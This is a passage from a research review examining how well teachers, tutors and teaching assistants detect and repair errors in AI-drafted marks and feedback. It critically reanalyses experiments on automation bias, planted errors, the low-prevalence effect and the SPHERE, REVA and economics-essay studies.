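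A language model used as the judge may overrate its own feedback. In Chen and colleagues' work on short answers, OpenAI's o1 rated its own feedback higher than human experts did. Students' reactions aren't enough to judge feedback quality either. In Coyne and colleagues' study, the teachers' ratings had no significant relationship with whether students liked or disliked a comment.

Planting errors avoids much of the argument over what counts as an error, because researchers know what they changed. It also lets them compare different kinds of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on objective errors. This is some evidence that omissions are not always harder to catch. However, planted errors may be easier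 to spot than those models make by themselves, and the drafts may also contain errors that nobody planted.

When nobody planted the faults, researchers should probably have several experts judge each draft independently and report how often they agree. *Dean of LLM Tutors* scored its human coders on a shared set of feedback, which gives some idea of how well a careful person can do. Studies can also report factual errors separately from matters of teaching style, which may not have a single right answer.

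### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not change reliably. This would be like moving from the suspicious reviewer towards the trusting one in the table above, with H falling from 84% to as little as 30% and no loss of skill. The effect was about as strong in professionals as in novices. Attention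 may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to people's minds drifting from the task.

The effect may be smaller in feedback review, for several reasons. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, less often than faults appear in many audits, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect. It was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and teachers seldom find out that they missed something. In some sorting tasks without this information, the effect reversed, and people widened their idea of a target as real ones became rarer. A teacher who did this would start finding fault with sound drafts as the model improved. Nearly all of this research involves looking for things in pictures,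 and results with phishing emails, which people have to read, are mixed.

Rare faults also make H hard to measure. A teacher who reviews 100 drafts at the Munich error rate sees about seven flawed ones, too few to estimate that teacher's true detection rate well. If the teacher catches all seven, d' can't be calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues use a common fix, which replaces a perfect score with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of flawed drafts, so seven out of seven counts as 93%.

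Researchers can get more data by planting errors in a third or half of the drafts, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than usual. Such an experiment can estimate d' reasonably well, though its detection rate will probably be higher than the rate in a course where most drafts are sound.

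## Experiments that give teachers and tutors a wrong suggestion

Researchers who plant an error in a suggestion can change one thing at a time, such as who supposedly made the suggestion or how much work it takes to disagree. Most of these experiments use marks or yes/no judgements instead of written comments.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to check a mark for a student's work. The mark was always wrong by three points out of ten. The researchers tested whether teachers would correct it less if they thought an algorithm had given it.

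### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with five answers and a suggested mark of 5. A list on the screen stated whether each answer was correct. About half the teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

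The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one. If the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was 5, a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 8 had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Mean gap, "colleague" | Mean gap, "algorithm" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
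| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. The published figure is a 22% larger gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. This is a difference of 0.302 points divided by the mean gap of 1.386 points when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. The raw means differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. The 0.302 comes from a regression that adjusts for how generously the teachers had marked an earlier exercise and for their subject, county, age, education and experience, among other things. These adjustments are reasonable, and the result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point. But the interval around the estimate is wide, with a lower end of 0.1 points.

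The label also accounts for little of the uncorrected error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, leaving 46% of the original error. Those who thought an algorithm had given it left 53%. When the mark was too lenient, teachers left at least 60% of the error under either label.

Some of this may not be error. In optional remarks at the end of the survey, several teachers wrote that they take illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life into account. One asked how to mark a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher like this might give 4 to a student with one correct answer because 4 seems right, regardless of the suggested mark. Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so nobody knows what they would have given without one.

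The lenient result is also less certain than "no effect" suggests. Its interval reaches 0.41, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also analysed all the teachers together and found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence that direction matters. The experiment's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), lists two aims, which were to compare how teachers perceive recommendations from people and from AI, and to find out what drives those perceptions. Neither aim concerns the direction of the error, so it would be useful to repeat the contrast.

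### Seeing an error and correcting it

The screen showed which answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. The experiment therefore measures whether teachers were willing to overrule a mark much more than whether they could detect a bad one. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates capture deference to the source of the mark and not oversight under the uncertainty of real marking.

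They also argue that if experts miss visible errors in marks, they are even less likely to detect subtler flaws in teaching material written by AI. This doesn't follow, because the teachers may have seen the error and chosen to correct only part of it. Someone who thinks a 5 should be an 8 can settle on 6.5 out of respect for the first marker. It is much harder to compromise on a comment that a loop misses the last number when it actually misses the first. A reviewer may well fail to notice that mistake, but one who does notice it has little reason to correct only half of it.

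The design has other limits as a test of review. All the suggested marks were wrong, so a teacher who distrusted every suggestion would have done well. It also meant the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate or d'. Each teacher judged a single case in a survey that typically took seven minutes, whereas a teacher marking thirty scripts might get tired or learn what kind of mistake the system makes.

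The algorithm was only a label. The student's work and the wrong mark were identical under both labels, so only the named source could explain the difference. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4o mark the exercises and found that it made similar mistakes. But teachers who use a real system learn how often it is right, and usually get some explanation of its marks.

A later trial by two of the same researchers should address some of these problems. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a registered plan for 3,000 teachers to mark a real student's handwritten answers. A thousand would work without AI, a thousand with an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand with an assistant that the researchers had set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The group without AI would show how teachers mark when they get no suggestions. The trial also varies the student's name to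 test whether AI reduces or increases teachers' own biases. It was due to end on 10 July 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

### Why a harsh algorithm might persuade teachers

After giving their own mark, the Greek teachers rated the first marker's ability, understanding, fairness, intentions and sense of responsibility, each from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the label would change a teacher's opinion of the marker, and that opinion would change how much the teacher corrects. The analysis multiplies the sizes of these two effects to get an indirect effect.

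For harsh marks, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.218 points and the one through responsibility was 0.143. The other three indirect effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Goulas and colleagues report the first two as 73% and 47% of the total effect. The perceptions overlap, so these percentages are not separate shares and add up to more than 100. They suggest that teachers let the harsh algorithm's mark stand because they saw the algorithm as competent and accountable. They also cite older research on how people perceive negative evaluators, and suggest that harshness can be a sign of competence.

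This explanation is hard to reconcile with the same article's report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both cases, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Megalokonomou also told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that teachers had rated AI as less competent than a human colleague. If the algorithm's label lowered the ability rating, the first step is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second step is negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought more highly of the marker corrected more, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

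The results for the lenient case are more coherent. All five indirect effects were negative, between −0.138 and −0.302, which fits the idea that a low opinion of the algorithm led teachers to correct its generous marks by more. But the label's total effect was close to zero. In both cases teachers rated the marker after deciding on a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion to justify the mark. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive for reasons like this.

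They also looked at which teachers the label affected most. With harsh marks, the difference between labels was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The difference was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, those less confident with technology and those who taught science or mathematics. Some of the intervals overlap, and they advise caution in comparing the groups.

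The Monash University press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is less cautious. Megalokonomou says in it that the people who might be expected to be the most capable users of AI were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark. The estimates don't quite show this. They compare the two labels within each group, so a small difference among older teachers could mean that they corrected marks well under both labels or badly under both. The headline also leaves out the lenient marks, for which the experiment found no greater trust in AI.

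### What people assume about the source

The Greek teachers were told where the mark came from, but in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to guess the source of feedback. They gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson on right-angled triangles and the Pythagorean theorem, along with one of 30 written feedback messages about it. Experts had written ten of the messages, fellow students another ten and ChatGPT-4 the rest, all from the same instructions.

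The trainees were poor at identifying who had written each message. They correctly identified 46% of the students' messages, 40% of the experts' and 36% of ChatGPT-4's, while random guessing would give about 33%. They seem to have judged partly by length. The messages they attributed to experts were about 39 words longer than those they attributed to AI, although ChatGPT-4's messages were nearly as long as the experts'.

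Among the 85 trainees whose feedback came from ChatGPT-4, those who thought a fellow student had written it rated its usefulness 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who recognised it as AI. Those who thought an expert had written it rated it about a point higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trainees made these guesses themselves, so believing that a person wrote the feedback may have raised their ratings, or finding it useful may have led them to conclude that a person wrote it.

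In an experiment that Jacobsen and colleagues summarise, Mertens and colleagues randomly labelled AI-written messages "AI" or "teacher". Teachers found the messages less credible, useful and fair under the AI label, and 73% preferred the version with the teacher label. Explaining how a language model produces text did not change their ratings.

So an AI label can make teachers think less of a comment, while in Greece it made them more likely to let a harsh mark stand. These results are compatible because what people say about a source can differ from what they do with its advice. Jacobsen and colleagues found a similar difference. When the trainees rewrote the learning goal, only the quality of the feedback predicted how many of its suggestions they used. The actual author, whether the trainee had identified the author correctly, and the trainee's opinion of the message made no significant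 difference.

That finding is weaker evidence about trust than it seems. Trainees were instructed to carry out the feedback's suggestions and not to follow their own ideas, so even those who distrusted the feedback had a reason to use it. The analysis also covered only 160 of the trainees. The feedback contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether a mistaken belief about the author makes people miss mistakes.

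### Labels, reasons and highlights

AI systems often give reasons for their suggestions, and bad reasons might help people spot bad suggestions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Knows Best?*, using a task closer to reviewing feedback. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a mathematics problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort instead of their talent, so "good job" doesn't count. Forty-seven participants were trained tutors and 48 were lay people recruited online, and all first took a short lesson on giving praise.

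Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five formats. One format had no AI. In the other four, GPT-4 supplied a verdict, either alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words of the message highlighted, or with both. The researchers arranged for GPT-4's verdict to be wrong on four of the 20 messages in each of these four formats. On three of those four messages, GPT-4 rejected praise that was effective.

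| What participants saw | Tutors: errors when AI was wrong | Lay people: errors when AI was wrong | Tutors: errors when AI was right | Lay people: errors when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
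| Verdict, highlights and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

When GPT-4 gave only a verdict, tutors agreed with it on 66% of the messages it got wrong, and lay people on 75.5%. On their own, these figures greatly exaggerate the AI's effect, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on messages that people also found difficult. The same people got about half of such messages wrong without any AI, so the wrong verdict added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 22 to the lay people's. Any experiment that reports how often people follow bad advice needs a comparison like this, which the Greek experiment lacks.

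The table also shows that the AI's correct bare verdicts did little more than offset the harm from its wrong ones. For every 20 messages, a bare verdict led tutors to make about 0.6 more mistakes on the four that GPT-4 got wrong and about 0.7 fewer on the 16 it got right. Their accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.3%. If tutors reacted the same way to more and less accurate systems, a bare verdict would help them only if it was right more than about 76% of the time. They probably wouldn't react in exactly the same way, since people adjust to how reliable a system seems.

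Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased errors when GPT-4's verdict was wrong and significantly reduced them when it was right, so it evidently served more as a reason to agree than as something to check. Highlights had no significant effect in either case. None of the explanations significantly improved overall accuracy, although tutors spent ten to twelve seconds on a message with an explanation, compared with about six on one with only a verdict.

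Lay people did better than tutors overall, with 74.7% of their judgements correct against 71.2%. GPT-4 alone would have scored 80%. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, in which experienced tutors override correct advice because they trust their own judgement. But the tutors had an average age of 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the lay people, so they had no measurable expertise on this task. A person who is right 70% of the time will do better by agreeing with a system that is right 80% of the time than by overriding it, but deferring to the model could be a serious mistake for a lecturer whose knowledge of the subject is better than the model's.

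The correct answers were open to some dispute, because the two experienced tutors who classified the messages sometimes disagreed and a researcher then settled those cases. GPT-4's "mistakes" quite possibly included a disproportionate share of these borderline messages, which would explain why people without AI did no better than chance on them. With only four wrong verdicts per format, each participant's score also moves in steps of 25 percentage points, so the averages are more informative than individual scores.

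The design could also have inflated trust by making GPT-4's first five verdicts correct in every format. The researchers did this so that participants would not lose confidence in it early on. A much larger experiment suggests that these early correct verdicts may not have mattered much.

### The work of disagreeing

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen all the figures themselves. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven, four of which were wrong.

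The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the participants only had to click "incorrect". The others also had to find the correct figure in the table and enter it. People who had to supply a correction missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures.

Accuracy was slightly higher when people had to supply a correction, at 68% against 66%, though a regression that took account of participants' characteristics found no difference. The added work seems to have shifted c, people's readiness to object, without making them worse at telling right from wrong. The article's abstract covers only part of this result, presenting it as a cognitive shortcut in which extra work makes people accept wrong suggestions. Laziness is one explanation for the shift. Another is that some people who suspected an error looked for the correct figure, found the one the AI had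 given, and changed their minds, as a good reviewer should.

Reviewing feedback involves the same imbalance, because a teacher can accept a draft with one click but has to write something to correct it. The trade-off differs from the one in the emissions task, since a teacher who needlessly rewrites a sound comment wastes a few minutes and usually does no harm, while a missed error may mislead a student. So even if overall accuracy stayed the same, a shift towards accepting drafts could be bad for students. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide which outputs are wrong and another correct them. In a course, a simpler version would be to let a teaching assistant flag a doubtful draft without having to fix it.

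Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the others. Beck and colleagues think people may already have been trying hard. The bonus was also small, and most participants had no chance of winning it.

The type of error made far more difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a misprint, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. On one table, where the figure attributed to AI was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules, only 21% of people answered correctly. The same probably applies to conceptual errors in feedback, such as the confused correlations in the Munich messages, because effort doesn't make up for not knowing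 the subject.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The Greek teachers thought poorly of AI and still accepted its harsh marks, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Beck and colleagues compared people with one another, while the Greek finding is about the average teacher. Scepticism also helped in the emissions task because more than half of the seven figures that counted were wrong. If 7% had been wrong, as in the Munich mock exam, the sceptics' extra false alarms could easily have outweighed the extra errors they caught. Like the Greek experiment, this one had no comparison group working without suggestions.

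Beck and colleagues added work only when participants disagreed with a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) added work whether participants agreed or disagreed, and got a much better result. Their participants were students on a data science course at an American university who had each written a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to each proposal. The researchers had instructed it to make four sound and four flawed. The four flawed suggestions were a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, a conclusion that would not follow from the results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

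All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and half of them also had to write a brief reason each time. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who gave none. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (86% with reasons, 81% without). Giving reasons therefore made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a detection, d' was about 1.3 with reasons and about 0.5 without.

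The comparison with the emissions task is loose, since the two experiments differ in almost everything else. Still, it suggests that the effect of extra work depends on which choice it discourages. If reviewers have to justify accepting a suggestion, they no longer have a reason to agree just to save time. A tool for reviewing feedback could ask them to explain briefly why a draft is right before they send it, instead of asking for work only when they object.

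The students' reasons were often weak, though. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote little more than "worth adding" or "stronger evidence". Others relied on a general rule, such as "more data is always better", without considering whether the suggested data were relevant to their proposal. Students who rejected the faulty conclusion had usually spotted what was wrong with it. Those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often said only that the change was unnecessary, so they may have thought it through or just guessed correctly. Tao and colleagues can't tell from the experiment whether writing the reasons made students think harder or whether the delay alone was enough.

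A teacher would also have to do this many more times. Excluding students who accepted everything, the typical student took about five minutes to judge eight suggestions with reasons and two minutes without. At that pace, a teacher would need about an hour to judge a hundred drafts with reasons and 25 minutes without.

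## Laboratory reviews of feedback text: errors caught, partly repaired and missed

Most experiments that show people wrong suggestions use marks or yes/no judgements. Nobody seems to have published one that plants faults in written feedback on student work and measures how well reviewers detect and repair them. The closest is a laboratory study of 20 programming instructors, which measured the average quality of messages before and after review but tracked few individual faults.

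### Twenty instructors and a replayed class

Tang and colleagues ran the study to test SPHERE, a system that drafts feedback while a programming class is in progress. They had recorded a university class in which 111 students wrote a Python function to count the numbers below 100 in a list, then discussed their attempts in groups. Each instructor watched the recording as if the class were live and tried to help as many struggling students as possible. An on-screen panel listed the most serious problems in the class. The instructor picked a problem, had a language model draft feedback for the students with that problem, and could then edit the messages, send them unchanged or not send them.

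Ten instructors used a plain interface with a standard prompt that they could rewrite. The prompt asked for feedback based on the student's recent code and discussion. The other ten used a structured interface, where they chose what kind of help to give (a hint, an explanation or a check on the student's understanding) and which components to include, such as a strategy, an example or a next step. The draft feedback showed each component in its own colour, with the relevant code and conversation beside it.

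The instructors generated 5,049 messages, edited 107 and sent 715. Two researchers then scored random samples of 1% of the generated messages, 20% of the edited ones and 10% of those sent.

| Interface | Messages | Incorrect | Shallow | High-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Generated | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Plain | Sent | 45% | 9% | 46% |
| Structured | Generated | 14% | 5% | 81% |
| Structured | Sent | 9% | 11% | 80% |

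The "incorrect" category covered false and misleading statements, but also confusing wording, harsh criticism with no guidance on how to improve, and answers given without an explanation. "Shallow" messages were true but too vague to help much. Because the scoring doesn't separate false statements from the other faults, the 45% is not a rate of false statements.

Tang and colleagues also describe this experiment in the REVA paper, as preliminary research for that system. The instructors and the 5,871 messages are the same, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

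### How much the review filtered out

With the plain interface, 45% of the messages the instructors sent in the sample were incorrect, about the same share as in the model's drafts. Effective review should have lowered that share. About 44 of every 100 drafts were incorrect. If the instructors had recognised half of these and held them back, 28% of the messages they sent would have been incorrect. If they had repaired them instead, the share would have been 22%.

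The 20 instructors also had many messages to choose from, and together they sent only one for every seven that the model generated. They didn't necessarily reject the rest, though. The model wrote drafts in batches, and instructors may have run out of time or moved on to another problem before reading them all.

With the structured interface, the share of incorrect messages fell from 14% to 9%, but the share of shallow messages rose by about as much, and the share of high-quality ones stayed at about 80%. Some instructors may have deleted a false claim without replacing it with a true one, which would turn an incorrect message into a vague one. The change is at least as likely to be noise, because a 1% sample of the generated messages is only about 50 for both interfaces together, so five percentage points is roughly one message. The two researchers also found shallow messages hard to identify.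 Working separately, they agreed on 53% of them, compared with 86% of incorrect messages and 96% of high-quality ones, and they settled the rest by discussion.

Nearly all of the structured interface's advantage therefore existed before review. Its users sent a much higher share of high-quality messages (80% against 46%), but the model had also generated a much higher share for them (81% against 46%). The figures support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that SPHERE helped instructors create better feedback, but they don't show that it helped instructors filter out bad feedback.

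The small samples also limit what can be concluded about the plain interface. Based on the spread that Tang and colleagues report, and treating the generated and sent samples as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change in the share of incorrect messages runs from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 30. The best guess is that the instructors filtered out very little, but the data can't rule out that they removed more than half of the incorrect messages.

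Another problem is that the researchers sampled generated and sent messages separately and did not follow each message from draft to delivery, so the two samples may have concerned different students. The instructors' job was to help struggling students, and muddled code is harder to comment on, just as wrong answers were for GPT-4 in the Munich mock exam. If instructors concentrated on the hardest cases, they could have caught quite a few errors and still sent messages with the same error rate as the generated messages overall.

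They also worked very fast. Two of the three tasks lasted six minutes each, and the average instructor sent about 36 messages. The whole session took 45 minutes, including the tutorial and the interview, so instructors must have spent far less than 75 seconds on each message on average. The 12 instructors in the later REVA comparison took 80 to 90 seconds per message. A teacher who goes through homework in the evening has more time, so the result may apply more to feedback during a live class than to feedback on homework.

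The results are even harder to interpret because instructors could write their own prompts, so they may not have reviewed the same drafts. Those with the plain interface changed the prompt 1.8 times on average. One told the model to shorten its response and not to give away answers. Such requests concern style and teaching method, and a shorter message could easily be less accurate. If an instructor mostly sent messages generated from a later prompt, the difference between generated and sent messages reflects both the new prompt and the review.

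The panel of serious problems was another source of error in both interfaces. A language model compiled it, and in a test the model correctly classified problems as critical or not 71% of the time. An instructor who trusted the panel could therefore spend time on students who didn't need help and overlook some who did, even if they edited the feedback carefully.

The instructors do not seem to have worried much about this. Those who used the plain interface felt nearly as much in control of the drafts as those who used the structured one, and if anything found the drafts slightly easier to control.

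### What the edits repaired

The edited messages are more useful as evidence because the researchers scored them before and after the edit. The researchers grouped incorrect and shallow messages together as low-quality.

| Quality before and after the edit | Plain interface | Structured interface |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 20% | 22% |
| Low, then still low | 45% | 0% |
| High, then still high | 30% | 78% |
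| High, then low | 5% | 0% |

With the plain interface, 65% of the messages that instructors edited were low-quality before editing. Editing made fewer than a third of those high-quality (20 out of 65), and it made about one in seven of the high-quality messages low-quality. After editing, half of the messages were low-quality.

The "still low" category covers both partial repairs and edits that left the fault in place. If an instructor replaced a false diagnosis with something true but vague, the message went from incorrect to shallow and still counts as low, although the student no longer reads anything false. So does a message where the instructor only added a friendly greeting to a false diagnosis. In that case the instructor may never have noticed the fault, so the repair rate for faults that instructors did notice could be well above a third.

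With the structured interface, every low-quality message that an instructor edited became high-quality, but there may have been as few as two such messages. Tang and colleagues give percentages without counts, and the smallest counts that fit are 20 edits with the plain interface and 9 with the structured one. Their total, 29, exceeds the roughly 21 in a 20% sample, so Tang and colleagues may have rounded up for each instructor or averaged the percentages across instructors.

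The SPHERE study reports a significant difference between the interfaces (p = 0.001) and concludes that SPHERE made instructors more likely to turn low-quality messages into high-quality ones. But the test appears to compare all four rows of the table together, and instructors using SPHERE's structured interface mostly edited messages that were already good. On the smallest possible counts, the relevant comparison is two of two low-quality messages repaired with SPHERE against four of 13 with the other interface. Chance alone would produce a result like that about one time in seven.

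Low-quality messages were only somewhat more common among the messages instructors edited than among all generated messages. They made up 65% of edited messages and 54% of all messages with the plain interface, and 22% and 19% with the structured one. The gaps should have been much bigger if instructors were editing mostly to remove faults.

In the REVA paper, two researchers classified all 107 edits, some in more than one category. Fifty-five edits changed the level of detail, 41 added an issue that the draft had not mentioned, and 42 added encouragement or other personal language.

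The invented draft about the averaging function wrongly told the student that the loop misses the last number, and it never mentioned the empty list. An instructor who added an issue could repair the omission with a line about the empty list, but the false sentence would still be there. Changing the level of detail could improve the draft or make it worse. Shortening the diagnosis to "check the range of your loop" would remove the false claim but leave a rather vague message, while expanding it would give the student a fuller explanation of something untrue. Adding "nice work so far!" would repair nothing in this draft, although a kinder tone could help one that was too harsh.

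None of the three categories covers corrections of false statements, even though 44% of the drafts from the plain interface were incorrect. Instructors may have seldom made such corrections, or the researchers may have counted them as added issues. Even if they did, at least 66 of the 107 edits added no issue. One instructor told the researchers that short, simple feedback was easier for both instructor and student to understand, and length is also much easier to see than accuracy.

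Editing could not have changed the overall results much, because the instructors edited so few messages. Even if they sent every message they edited, they sent at least 608 of the 715 (85%) without an edit. If that proportion also held for the plain interface alone, roughly 46% of the messages its users sent were low-quality and unedited, and 7% or 8% were low-quality despite an edit. Some of the low-quality, unedited messages were merely shallow, and an instructor with six minutes may have read them and decided they were good enough.

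Some instructors didn't read the whole draft. One said that "sometimes I don't really look at the next step", because the model often just suggested talking to the rest of the group. Skipping that part is a sensible way to save time, but the instructor will miss any error in it.

### How teaching assistants notice faults

Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) studied what reviewers think as they read feedback, which scores like these don't show. In *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, they asked five teaching assistants on an introductory economics course to think aloud while reading GPT-4o's comments on student essays, in 20 one-hour sessions across four assignments. The assistants had already graded the same essays in the normal way, so they could compare GPT-4o's comments with their own. The researchers did not plant errors or calculate a detection rate.

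Taking each item of the grading rubric separately, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences in the essay, assessed whether they met the requirement, and wrote a comment. The assistants saw these comments in a Word document, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Each comment also showed the rubric item, GPT-4o's assessment and a stock comment that the course's instructors had written for students who missed that item.

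This layout made some errors easy to spot. GPT-4o tended to reject correct answers that didn't use the rubric's words, such as "the demand curve shifts leftwards" for a decrease in demand. With the student's sentence highlighted next to the verdict, an assistant could see the mistake and overrule it. One assistant said of the highlights that "even if it's sometimes incorrect, that's what you can check". GPT-4o also confused "demand" (how much people would buy at every possible price) with "quantity demanded" (how much they buy at one price). After two essays, the same assistant had worked out which rubric items GPT-4o was likely to get wrong and mostly ignored its verdicts on those.

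Highlights made no significant difference in the experiment on tutors' praise described earlier, but people in that experiment were judging short messages, which left little to search through. In an essay, a highlight can save the reader from searching for the sentence the verdict is about. Nobody measured whether the economics assistants caught more errors with the highlights, so they may only have felt that the highlights helped.

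The assistants noticed other faults because they knew the course. One saw that a student had used concepts outside the scope of the assignment, which GPT-4o had not flagged. Another thought students did not need to spell out a certain point so late in the semester. One rubric item required students to explain why the third party affected by a market has no say in it, which makes little sense if the student has chosen animals as the third party. A reviewer who had only the rubric and the essay would probably have missed some of these faults.

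Highlights can also lead reviewers to miss things. The assistant who liked checking them said it would be quicker to see what the AI had picked out than to read the essay carefully twice, but also worried about overlooking sentences that weren't highlighted. Almost all of the assistants said they would read the essay and form their own view before looking at the AI's comments, which would be a good defence against omissions.

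In the study, the assistants had graded the essays beforehand, so they could not start with the highlights. Instructors in the ValiAssist study could choose, and they seldom worked through the student's code first. Outside the study, an assistant with fifty essays left may well start with the highlights.

The assistants were also keen to use GPT-4o's praise, which they seldom had time to write themselves. One would add a positive comment "just as it is". GPT-4o gave praise when it judged that a student had met a requirement, but its standard was sometimes too low. It accepted one student's statement that a policy set a binding minimum wage, although the assistant also wanted the student to explain the difference between binding and non-binding. (A minimum wage is binding if it is higher than the wage employers would otherwise pay.) Students find mistaken approval especially hard to detect,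 so praise needs at least as much checking as criticism.

The assistants also made mistakes. Two of them realised from GPT-4o's comments that they had overlooked rubric criteria when grading, and one said, "Wow, I feel like I'm not catching a lot of things." Drafts can therefore improve a reviewer's judgement as well as mislead it. An assistant also applied one rubric item inconsistently. The item required students to call automation and labour "substitutes", and the assistant accepted "alternatives" from one student but took marks off for it in a different session.

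Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistants found AI mistakes easy to correct. This can only apply to mistakes the assistants noticed, because a mistake that all five overlooked would not show up in a think-aloud study.

### Why a repair may stop halfway

The rubric item about automation and labour also led to a comment that shows how a reviewer could fix one fault and miss another. GPT-4o advised a student to "mention that automation and labor are substitutes in consumption". The essay showed no sign that the student understood how the two were related, so the assistant thought the comment would do little to help and wanted to guide the student towards explaining how the demand for automation was shifting.

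The comment's more obvious fault is that it gives the student the exact phrase to copy into the essay. A reviewer who notices this might change it to "Which economic term describes the relationship between automation and labour?" The student could still look up the term and put it in the essay without understanding the relationship. A reviewer could miss this because the new comment is short, accurate and phrased as a question, and it no longer reveals the answer.

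Finding one fault in a draft of feedback may make a reviewer less likely to find the next, perhaps because the reviewer stops looking once the first is fixed. Radiologists call a similar effect "satisfaction of search", in which someone who has found one abnormality on a scan becomes more likely to miss another. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect in reviews of feedback, and neither the SPHERE study nor the think-aloud study can show that it happens.

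A simpler explanation is that the remaining fault is often an omission, which a reviewer would have trouble finding even in a draft with no other errors. Borchers and colleagues cite work by Stamper and colleagues that found LLM feedback tends to overlook common student errors, so omissions are probably common. GPT-4o also tends to write one comment for each rubric item, which may add to the difficulty because each comment can be reasonable while the whole set misses the point. Some of the economics assistants dealt with this by writing one comment covering several items.

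Lack of time would have a similar effect, and so would lack of knowledge, if the reviewer shares the student's misunderstanding.

Some partial repairs are deliberate. A teacher may notice that the draft ignores the empty list but leave it until the student has fixed the loop. Students in Mihaylova and colleagues' web course reached a correct solution faster with hints about a single problem than with hints about several, so postponing a problem can be good teaching. A researcher can't tell from the edited text alone whether a teacher postponed a problem or missed it, and would have to ask.

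Researchers could separate some of these explanations fairly easily by planting the same subtle fault in every draft and adding an obvious one to half of them. If reviewers caught the subtle fault less often when the obvious one was also there, they probably stopped looking after finding the obvious one. If they caught it equally rarely in both versions, they more likely lacked knowledge or time, and a reminder to keep looking after the first edit would not help much.

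### An analogy from medicine
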